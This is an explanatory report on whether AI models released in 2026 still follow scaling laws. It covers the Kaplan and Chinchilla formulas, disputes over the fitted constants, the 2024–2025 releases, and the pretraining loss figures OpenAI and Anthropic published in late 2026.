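# Do the AI models released in 2026 show that scaling laws still hold, and how fast are capabilities improving?

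## What a scaling law says and what it leaves open

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates an AI model's prediction error to its size, the amount of data it was trained on and the computation used to train it. Most work on scaling laws concerns language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers fit the formula to many small training runs, then extrapolate to forecast the result of a much larger one. Whether these forecasts still hold for the models released in 2026 is a separate question from how fast the models' abilities are improving. Better methods can improve abilities without anyone training a larger model, and prediction error can keep falling as forecast while users notice little change.

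### How developers make and measure a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every token that could come next. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, developers run a very large body of text through the model and adjust the parameters to raise the probability it gives the token that actually came next. The result is a base model. Post-training is everything developers do to the base model before release. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems or programming exercises, and the training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. In the November 2026 essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,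 treats pretraining as the source of a model's abilities and the later techniques as ways to draw them out, though he grants that newer methods can blur the line between the stages.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Inference compute is the computation used each time someone runs the finished model, and it grows when the model reasons for longer before it answers. Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute a newer training method needs for the same result. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. A developer who doubles training compute and adopts a method twice as efficient has four times the effective compute.

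In a scaling law, "error" means the model's loss. The loss on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30. A model's loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average over text that was not in its training data, and lower is better. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among seven equally likely tokens. The loss cannot reach zero because real text is partly unpredictable, and the loss that would remain with unlimited compute and data is called the irreducible loss. Loss also depends on the test text and on how the developer splits it into tokens, so losses from different companies are not directly comparable.

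### The laws of 2020 and 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They found that loss follows a power law in model size, data and compute when neither of the other two is a bottleneck. In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. The exponents were 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute, so doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and using ten times the compute lowers it by about 11%. The network's proportions, such as its depth relative to its width, had little effect. Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from the trend at the upper end of their range, but noted that it must flatten eventually.

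The paper also recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much data. Large models of the next two years broadly followed that pattern. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but each was trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that this was a mistake. They trained over 400 models at DeepMind and found that size and data should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment of the parameters is and normally shrinks over a run. The 2020 experiments used one fixed schedule for every run, so losses recorded partway through made short training look worse than it would have with a schedule matched to its length.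 To test their conclusion, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but divided it differently, using a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more data (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every measure, scoring 67.6% against 60.0% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

Their formula is

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss. The term A / N^α is the extra error that comes from a network of finite size, and B / D^β is the extra error that comes from a finite amount of training. A and B set how large these errors are, while the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training compute is close to 6 × N × D, since each parameter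 costs about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training procedure corrects it.

For Chinchilla, the size term is 0.083 and the data term is 0.163, which gives a loss of about 1.94. Using ten times the compute and splitting the increase evenly multiplies both size and data by the square root of ten, to about 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The loss then falls to about 1.86, a drop of less than 4%, and another tenfold increase in compute would reduce it by even less. The formula predicts these diminishing returns, so seeing them does not mean the law has failed.

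### How firm the numbers are

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) re-estimated the constants. They recovered 240 of the DeepMind runs from the position and colour of the dots in a published figure, then refitted the formula. The original constants fit these data badly for two reasons. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped before it found the best values, as one of the lead authors later confirmed. DeepMind's paper also rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The original fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20 and the two other methods in the same paper agreed with 20. The new fit agrees with 20 as well. Its values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

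The table applies both sets of constants to Chinchilla and to larger budgets, always split evenly.

| Compute relative to Chinchilla | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| 10× | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.865 | 1.921 |
| 100× | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.814 | 1.886 |
| 1,000× | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.778 | 1.863 |

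Both columns level off, but towards different minimum losses. With the 2022 constants, a thousandfold increase takes the loss to 1.778, well below 1.817, the lowest possible loss under the refit. The largest model in the fitted data had about 16 billion parameters, so the lower rows extrapolate far beyond that data. Any argument that models are close to the irreducible loss relies on an estimate that differs by more than a tenth of a unit between two fits to overlapping data.

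The rule of equal growth has held up better than the constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis in a range of ways and found its guidance robust. But *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed over 50 papers on scaling and concluded that the choice of equation, training setup and fitting method can each change what a study finds, including the best ratio of tokens to parameters. The form of the equation is also unsettled. *Skaling* (2026) combines Chinchilla's exponents with the way the 2020 law ties size and data together, and mostly predicts losses with less error. In its hardest extrapolation, it reduces error by anywhere from a factor of six to almost nothing, depending on which runs were used in the fit.

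There is also no settled theory of why loss falls in this way. One account, from Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, is that a network has to represent many more features than it has dimensions, and the resulting interference adds an error inversely proportional to the network's width. Until a theory like this is well established, confidence that the law will hold at new scales has to rest on how well it has held at earlier ones.

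The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. A company that expects heavy use has reason to train a smaller model for longer, because it will be cheaper to run. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) calculates that a developer who wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, and expects it to process 10 trillion tokens in use, would use 28% less total compute by training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times the data. A new model that is smaller than its predecessor therefore does not show that the scaling law has failed.

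### Three claims under one name

Much of the argument about whether "scaling" is over mixes up different claims. The machine-learning blogger beren (2026), in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, points out that the clean result covers only parameters, a fixed distribution of data and loss on held-out text, but people now use the word for far more. The philosopher Toby Ord separates three things: the scaling law itself, which relates compute to loss; the yearly growth in the compute developers use to pretrain a leading model; and the practical value of each tenfold increase in compute, meaning what users can do with the new model that they could not do with the old one. Ord thinks the law may well hold without a break in the trend, but that growth in compute and the value of each tenfold increase have both declined.

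Testing a scaling law requires measuring the loss of a model trained with a known amount of compute, beyond the range of the original fit, on the same kind of data. A pause in spending is not evidence against the law, because a company can decline a larger training run for lack of chips, whatever it believes about the law. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an October 2025 article in the AI news outlet Transformer, reports an estimate by Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months.

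The practical value is hardest to determine because the formula has no term for it. Even a fall in loss of 0.07 could matter, since loss averages over every token, including the many easy ones, and a small change in the average could hide a large change on the few tokens that decide whether a proof is valid. A comment on *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, a forum post, offers some evidence that late gains matter. It points to experiments in which generative models, fine-tuned as classifiers, kept improving as their loss approached its floor. This shows that models can keep getting more useful as the loss curve flattens, but not how much usefulness a given fall in loss adds.

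### From loss to abilities

The best-known successful forecast from a scaling law is OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's final loss. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted a curve with an irreducible term to models that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any partial results, and the final loss came out very close to the curve. The loss was measured on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training set. Few other results in the field were predicted in advance across so large a gap in compute. However, outsiders cannot repeat the calculation because the report omits GPT-4's size and compute, and its chart shows compute only relative to GPT-4's.

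OpenAI also tried to forecast GPT-4's coding ability, measured by its success rate on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming tasks. The team left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were close for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest. The method extrapolates from the success rates of smaller models, so it works only on problems that those models sometimes solve. OpenAI acknowledged in its report that some capabilities remain hard to predict, and gave the example of a task on which earlier models had got worse with size until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

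Test results are hard to predict partly because of how probabilities become scores. A model gets a multiple-choice question right when it gives the correct option more probability than each wrong one. Loss depends on the probability of the correct text, not on how the rest is divided among the wrong options. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies this as the reason such scores are unpredictable. Averages are easier to predict. In *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) predicted loss from runs with 300 times less compute and found that error averaged over many tasks can be predicted from loss. Chinchilla's results fit that pattern. It beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects but scored 32% in college mathematics, where Gopher scored 37%.

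Pachocki similarly conceded in writing in 2026 that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which loss. Post-training and inference compute make abilities even harder to predict from pretraining loss, since a model that reasons at length can solve harder problems with no change in that loss.

Interpreting a model or chart from 2026 therefore requires knowing what the developer increased, which may have been training compute, data, inference compute or the efficiency of the method, and was often several at once. It also requires knowing whether the testers measured loss or a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks). A benchmark score also depends on the harness, the software that manages a model's tools, memory and attempts, and it stops separating the best models at saturation, when they solve nearly everything. Scaling laws put compute on the horizontal axis, while most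 charts of AI progress put the date there, and a line that steepens against the date may reflect only faster spending. A step change here means a rise well above the earlier trend for that date, so identifying one requires a trend to compare with. It also matters whether anyone predicted the result before the run ended, because a curve drawn afterwards through known points is much weaker evidence than a forecast like the one OpenAI made for GPT-4.

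## The reports of a slowdown in late 2024 and the releases of 2025

In November 2024, journalists reported that the next models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had improved less than the companies had hoped. The Information, a technology news site, broke the story with an article about an OpenAI model known internally as Orion. Headlines declaring scaling dead soon followed. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3, all released in 2025, are the obvious tests of that claim, but the companies increased different things in each model and did not disclose the training compute for any of them.

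### Who said what in November 2024

Bloomberg published a detailed account, which NDTV also ran as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are struggling to build more advanced AI*. All of its claims of disappointing results come from anonymous sources, and one comes from a single person.

| Model | Claim | Unnamed people behind it | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Orion | Missed its performance target and struggled with unfamiliar coding questions | Two | Declined to comment |
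| Google's next Gemini | Fell short of internal expectations | Three | "Pleased with the progress" |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus | Beat the older version, but by less than its size and cost warranted | One | Declined to comment |

Two people blamed Orion's coding results partly on a shortage of code to train on. Anthropic had removed wording from its website that described 3.5 Opus as coming soon, which fitted the story about the company, though a spokesperson called the removal a marketing decision. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called scaling laws "empirical regularities" and said he would bet on them continuing, though he wasn't certain. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "There is no wall", as quoted in *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch. Neither the anonymous sources nor the executives gave any measurements that an outsider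 could check.

The Information's sources said that Orion's gain over GPT-4 was smaller than GPT-4's gain over GPT-3, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*. They also said that Orion had matched GPT-4 after 20% of its training. Dataconomy's *OpenAI Orion is facing scaling challenges* (2024) repeats this claim and adds that the remaining 80% was unlikely to improve the model much. The Batch reported that Orion had matched GPT-4 after a quarter of its training.

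Neither claim conflicts with a scaling law. OpenAI's convention is that each whole number in the GPT series represents about a hundred times more compute, and Orion was probably a tenfold increase. If ability rises with the logarithm of compute, a tenfold increase should bring half the gain of a hundredfold one.

The 20% figure is also close to what the 2022 formula implies for a healthy training run. The formula predicts a loss of 1.937 for Chinchilla. Suppose a successor gets ten times the compute, split evenly between size and data. After 20% of its run, it has trained on about 0.9 trillion tokens and its predicted loss is 1.932, about the same as the finished Chinchilla's. Its predicted final loss is 1.865, so nearly all of its advantage comes in the last 80% of the run. This is only an illustration, because the formula describes finished runs and OpenAI has not disclosed Orion's size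 or data.

### GPT-4.5, a much larger pretraining run

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, cited two former employees who said that the company had meant to call it GPT-5, but that it never improved enough across the board to justify the name. In an interview reported in The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm"*, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said instead that OpenAI projects each model's performance from all its earlier ones, and that this model, at the next order of magnitude, performed as a GPT-4.5 should.

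The table gives scores from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025). GPT-4o was OpenAI's standard chat model at the time. o3-mini is a small reasoning model, meaning OpenAI trained it to work through a problem at length before answering.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high setting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
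| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance coding jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| MMMLU (exam questions in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, but a much cheaper model beat it easily at mathematics and bug fixing. Its clearest strength was knowledge. On PersonQA, a set of factual questions about people, it answered 78% correctly, compared with 28% for GPT-4o and 55% for the reasoning model o1, according to OpenAI's system card (2025), a safety and testing report. The research organisation METR estimated that GPT-4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person about 30 minutes. The system card also described GPT-4.5 as "not a frontier model". Kahn noted that OpenAI deleted this line within hours.

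It is harder to settle whether these gains were as large as a tenfold increase should bring. Chen said that the improvement on traditional benchmarks resembled the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but Bloomberg's sources had said three months earlier that Orion was not considered as big a step. Further post-training in between might explain some of the difference. OpenAI did not publish the projections Chen referred to, so his claim of a successful forecast is much weaker evidence than the GPT-4 loss curve. OpenAI staff said in a talk that test loss had remained predictable, according to passages the engineer Lockwood transcribed in *GPT 4.5*. The company's launch announcement gave benchmark scores but no loss figures.

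In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow tried to forecast GPT-4.5's benchmark scores independently. tmychow fitted a trend between pretraining compute and benchmark scores to eight Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released these models within eight months in 2024, and tmychow assumed that training methods had changed little between them. On the assumption that GPT-4.5 had ten times GPT-4's compute, the trend predicted scores that the model met or exceeded.

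The main weakness of this test, which a reader raised in a comment on the post, is that better post-training could keep a model on the trend even if pretraining were contributing less. Post-training had improved since GPT-4, and developers may have aimed it more closely at the benchmarks. Separating the two effects would require the base models, which OpenAI has not released. The test is still evidence against the claim that GPT-4.5 fell far below expectations for its compute. It also suggests that users were disappointed because they compared GPT-4.5 with smaller models that had improved over two years, rather than with the original GPT-4.

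GPT-4.5 was also expensive, at 15 to 30 times the price of GPT-4o. On 14 April 2025, less than seven weeks after launch, OpenAI told developers that it would withdraw the model from its API, the service through which other companies build on its models. It did so on 14 July and recommended the cheaper GPT-4.1. VentureBeat's *OpenAI moves forward with GPT-4.5 deprecation in API* (2025) reported that subscribers could still choose GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT, which an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed. The model remained there until 26 June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Legacy model access for Enterprise and Edu users*. Lockwood concluded that the model was "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws" because its qualities did not justify the cost of running it. This conclusion concerns the model's practical value and does not address whether its loss fell as forecast.

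### Why GPT-5 used less compute

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, broke the pattern of using a much larger training run for each new version number. Epoch AI estimated that the model probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's explanation, in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), begins with how little companies had been spending on post-training.

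Until around September 2024, most language models used about 100 times more compute in pretraining than in post-training. Epoch gave the example of a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. Tripling the pretraining would cost another $400 million, while tripling the post-training would cost another $4 million. Epoch judged that, with the new methods for training reasoning models, the extra $4 million would help at least as much as the extra $400 million. It also estimated that these methods could deliver the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining, though it said this figure is rough and varies by benchmark.

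OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But reinforcement learning requires running the model repeatedly on practice tasks, which is slower and more expensive with a larger model. The methods were new and needed many experiments, and good practice tasks take time to build. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors, especially Anthropic, whose models had been ahead at coding. Epoch thinks OpenAI scaled post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

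OpenAI did not try more pretraining compute with GPT-5, so the model isn't evidence that more had stopped helping. The decision does suggest that, in 2025, an extra dollar spent on post-training improved a model more than one spent on pretraining. Epoch's figures cover only the final training run, but it estimated from press reports that OpenAI's total spending on research and development compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Even the figure for the final run is ambiguous. Epoch considers it plausible that a larger model writes some of a smaller model's training data, and it isn't clear whether the larger model's compute should then count too.

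### Gemini 3 and an undisclosed amount of compute

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. In a post reproduced by Kellogg (2025), Oriol Vinyals, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, attributed the model's improvement simply to better pretraining and post-training. He said the jump from Gemini 2.5 was as big as any the team had seen, with "no walls in sight", and that post-training still had lots of room for improvement.

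Gemini 3 Pro was the first model to pass 1,500 on LMArena, a rating based on users' votes between pairs of answers, and it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on 19 of 20 benchmarks, according to the investor Tunguz. The review *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* reports that it scored 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. A version called Deep Think scored 45.1% at 100 times the cost, so the extra 14 points came from more inference compute, not a better base model. The same review quotes Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who had just launched his own leaderboard, calling Gemini 3 the largest leap in a long time. GPT-5.1 still led on several tests run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

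These gains are hard to interpret as evidence about scaling because Google did not publish the model's size or training compute. Outsiders made conflicting guesses about its size. Tunguz wrote, without giving a source, that Gemini 3 had the same trillion parameters as Gemini 2.5, and credited better algorithms along with better compute. Kellogg concluded that it was a much larger model, citing an analysis in which accuracy rose with size among models whose size is public. The release looks more like a conventional increase in scale if Kellogg is right, but if the size did not change, Google may have improved its data and methods, or trained for longer.

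Vinyals's statement fits either guess. "Improving pre-training" could mean more compute, better data or a more efficient method, and he did not say whether he measured the jump by loss or by benchmark scores. He had direct knowledge of the work, so his post is good evidence that Google's researchers still saw gains from pretraining. It cannot show that loss fell as much as a scaling law predicts for a given increase in compute.

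### Stalled or paused

By the end of 2025, there were two main interpretations of this record. One was that pretraining had stalled. Its supporters could cite the anonymous reports, the reception of GPT-4.5, and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. The publication Transformer described Grok 4 as pretrained on more data than any earlier model, yet not markedly better than smaller rivals. Some observers blamed weaker algorithms at xAI, which would make Grok 4 a poor test of scale alone. Ilya Sutskever and Gary Marcus made broader arguments that scaling was running out.

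On the other reading, companies had paused the growth of pretraining because their compute temporarily produced larger gains elsewhere. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, made this case in an interview that Sequoia Capital published as *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. He agreed that pretraining was hitting diminishing returns but saw no wall. He said returns had always diminished, since each equal step in intelligence takes a multiple of the previous compute. A pretraining run occupies a whole data centre for months, and the next step up has to wait years for a bigger one. Reasoning was new enough that researchers could make large improvements within six months, though McGrew expected those to become harder as well.

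Vladimir Nesov, who writes on AI compute, argued on the basis of hardware that there had been no real slowdown. He said that publicly released models through the end of 2024 used barely more pretraining compute than GPT-4, so there was little scaling to judge. He regarded Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, as the first to combine substantially more pretraining with up-to-date post-training, and guessed that they used 8 to 15 times GPT-4's pretraining compute. He expected steady growth until about 2028. He based these estimates on chip supply, not on disclosures by the companies.

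The pause explanation leads to testable predictions. Epoch AI expected post-training to become expensive enough within little more than a year that the cheap gains would end and companies would return to larger training runs. It thought GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Its analyst Josh You told Transformer that he did not expect a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027. The pause explanation would be in doubt if companies had the chips but still declined to run larger pretraining, or if they ran it and loss leveled off early.

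A shortage of data could also slow progress without any break in the scaling law. In the talk that Lockwood transcribed, OpenAI staff said that from GPT-4.5 onwards they were limited more by data than by compute in some respects. Under the 2022 formula, using ten times Chinchilla's compute lowers the loss by 0.072 if model size and data grow together, but by only 0.045 if the data stays fixed and all the extra compute goes into a larger model. The gap widens with the next tenfold increase. Synthetic data, which is text written by other models, is one possible remedy, but anonymous OpenAI employees cited in *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* said that it had made Orion too similar to earlier models. The staff in the talk hoped instead for methods that learn more from the same text, with gains of 10% or 20% at a time.

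## OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, published in November 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models from GPT-3.5 onwards, a figure that AI companies normally keep secret. The losses appeared in Jakub Pachocki's essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which he proposed that developers agree not to cross certain limits, based partly on loss, until they could monitor AI behaviour better. The published losses fell much faster in 2026 than in the three years before. If the measurements are sound, pretraining at OpenAI has not stalled. But OpenAI did not publish the compute used to train each model, which is needed to test whether the losses follow a scaling law.

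### What OpenAI measured

The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, which the company holds out of its training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. OpenAI had already used its own code for the GPT-4 forecast. In the 2025 talk that Lockwood transcribed, staff called the internal codebase their best held-out test because they know it isn't publicly available. They joked that a model "is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single repository that holds all of a company's code).

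Pachocki's essay gives rounded losses for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 gives more exact figures for several later models in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), its account of Anthropic's reply to the essay. The values for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 are approximate because they come from the newsletter writer thezvi's comparison with earlier models on OpenAI's chart. The value for GPT-5.6 Sol is also approximate and comes from a comparison by Microsoft. The last column converts each loss into the average probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct next token.

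| Model, in order of release | Loss of its base model | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | 40.5% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 41.6% |
| o3 | 0.902 | 40.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | close to GPT-4 | about 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | close to GPT-4.5 | about 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0.82 | about 44% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 46.7% |
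| Unreleased internal model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48.1% |

The rise from 40% to 47% compounds over a passage of text. Because its loss is 0.15 lower per token, the newer model gives a typical 100-token stretch of the real code a probability about three million (e^15) times as high as the older model does.

The loss of OpenAI's base models fell by only about 0.01 between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o3 in April 2025, while its models improved enormously at mathematics and programming. thezvi concluded that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. GPT-4.5 was the exception, with a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's. The difference is small, but it shows that the larger pretraining run did produce a better predictor, and evidence of this was missing at its launch. The loss began to fall quickly after GPT-5.2.

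### The break in early 2026

Two days after Pachocki's essay, METR published an analysis of the data, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It plots the losses of 13 models against their release dates and fits two straight lines that meet at a break, leaving the unreleased internal model out of the fit. The best fit puts the break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. The exact ratio is uncertain because there are so few models, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times.

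Loss also fell unevenly during the slow period. It fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5, released in 2022, to GPT-4, released in March 2023. Those releases were at most 15 months apart, so the rate was at least 0.06 a year, about three times the average for the whole period. After that, most of the other models released before 2026 had a loss close to GPT-4's. The fast decline of 2026 therefore looks more exceptional when compared with this unusually long plateau than with the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

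Release dates can also misrepresent the pace of progress in pretraining. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, which suggests that OpenAI built both on the same base model or on very similar ones. If so, the 13 points come from fewer than 13 separate pretraining runs. A company that keeps releasing products built on an old base model will produce a flat line on this chart even while its researchers improve their pretraining methods. When it trains a new base model, the chart will show several years of improvement at once.

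gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that this is roughly what happened. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. That date is close to METR's break. By gw's estimate, five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, and outside estimates put the length of the largest training runs at three or four months. OpenAI would therefore have had time to fix its pretraining problems, apply the accumulated research, and then use its spare compute for one or more larger runs. gw did not claim to have proved this, but called it the explanation that others have to beat and criticised METR's post for leaving it out.

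OpenAI gives a similar explanation. A footnote to Pachocki's essay attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI knows what it changed, so its explanation carries more weight than an outsider's reconstruction, but the footnote does not separate the effect of research from that of compute.

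Any forecast based on the steeper line depends on why the line steepened. If OpenAI was mostly catching up, the decline should slow once it has used its stored-up research and compute. The internal model's loss is another 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's, so any catching up had not ended by November. A lasting increase in the pace of research would keep the line steep for longer. To tell which explanation is right, outsiders would need to know when OpenAI finished each pretraining run and how much compute the run used.

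### Whether the measurement is misleading

According to thezvi, Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubted this but accepted that it was possible. The measurement method could distort the curve in several ways, not all in the same direction.

OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between the models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, and OpenAI switched to o200k with GPT-4o. It isn't clear whether the published chart, which reports the average loss per token, corrects for the switch. The total loss over a passage depends little on how the passage is divided, so a tokenizer that produces fewer, longer tokens raises the average.

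Suppose, for illustration, the new tokenizer needs 5% fewer tokens for the same code. Measured in the old tokens, o3's loss would then be about 0.857, and the fall from GPT-4 to o3 would be 0.05 instead of the 0.01 in the uncorrected chart. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss would be about 0.723, so the fall from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra would be almost unchanged at 0.13. This correction would make the earlier period less flat and the break less sharp, but it would not remove the decline in 2026, because the switch happened two years earlier. A tokenizer change could have lowered the recent losses only if there had been a second one, to a tokenizer with shorter tokens.

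OpenAI acknowledges that the amount of held-out text is small. This makes each model's average loss less certain, but every model is tested on the same text, so much of the error cancels when two models are compared. As a rough estimate, suppose that two models' losses on a single token typically differ by about 1, and that the test contains only 10,000 independent tokens. The chance error in the difference between their averages would be 1 divided by the square root of 10,000, or 0.01. The 0.002 gap between GPT-4o and o3 could then easily be chance, but the 0.141 gap between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra would be about 14 times the error. Neighbouring tokens in code are not independent, so the true error is larger for a test of a given length, but noise is still an unlikely explanation for a decline that continues across several models.

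A more serious objection is that changes in OpenAI's training data could lower the loss on this test without an equal improvement on other text. The test contains one company's code. If OpenAI increased the share of code in its training data, or trained on synthetic code written in a similar style, the loss would fall faster on this test than on books or web pages, even if the test text had not leaked. Results on a second, unrelated body of text would show how much of the decline is specific to code.

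Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, announced that Microsoft had run its base model, MAI-2 Base, on OpenAI's test with OpenAI's permission and got a loss of 0.819. He described this as in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies use the same tokenizer, so the losses are directly comparable. Microsoft's result makes it less likely that a loss near 0.82 depends on training on OpenAI's internal code. But Microsoft has access to the test set and reported its own result, and it too may have trained on a great deal of code. A single model also cannot confirm the shape of OpenAI's curve over time.

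Companies with different tokenizers could instead report bits per byte, as Suleyman suggested. That measure divides the total loss by the length of the original text, so it doesn't depend on how each company splits the text into tokens. The companies would also need a shared test set, and they could use a company's own code for this only if they were willing to show it to one another.

Anthropic's data provide a better check on the shape of the curve. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, published the pretraining losses of the Claude models on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Faisal noted in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) that only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, because Anthropic uses its own test data and units.

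According to 机器之心, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for three successive Sonnet models between June 2024 and February 2025. It was 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November 2026. The loss fell by about 0.020 a year up to Mythos Preview and 0.043 a year from then on, though the second rate is rough because it mixes released and unreleased models. A second company measuring on different data therefore also saw its loss fall faster in 2026, which counts against OpenAI's decline being purely an artefact. It gives less support to the size of the acceleration, since Anthropic's rate roughly doubled while OpenAI's rose about sevenfold.

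### Why losses plotted against dates cannot test a scaling law

Even if OpenAI's measurements are accurate, the chart doesn't show why loss fell faster, because it plots loss against date, while a scaling law relates loss to compute. OpenAI could have spent more on compute for each run while the law held exactly, or it could have improved its training methods without spending more. Loss could even fall faster after the law had started to fail, if compute increased enough.

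The Chinchilla formula can show how much is missing. When a developer divides a compute budget in the best way between model size and data, both reducible error terms shrink at the same rate, and the formula simplifies to

L = E + K / C^γ, with γ = αβ / (α + β)

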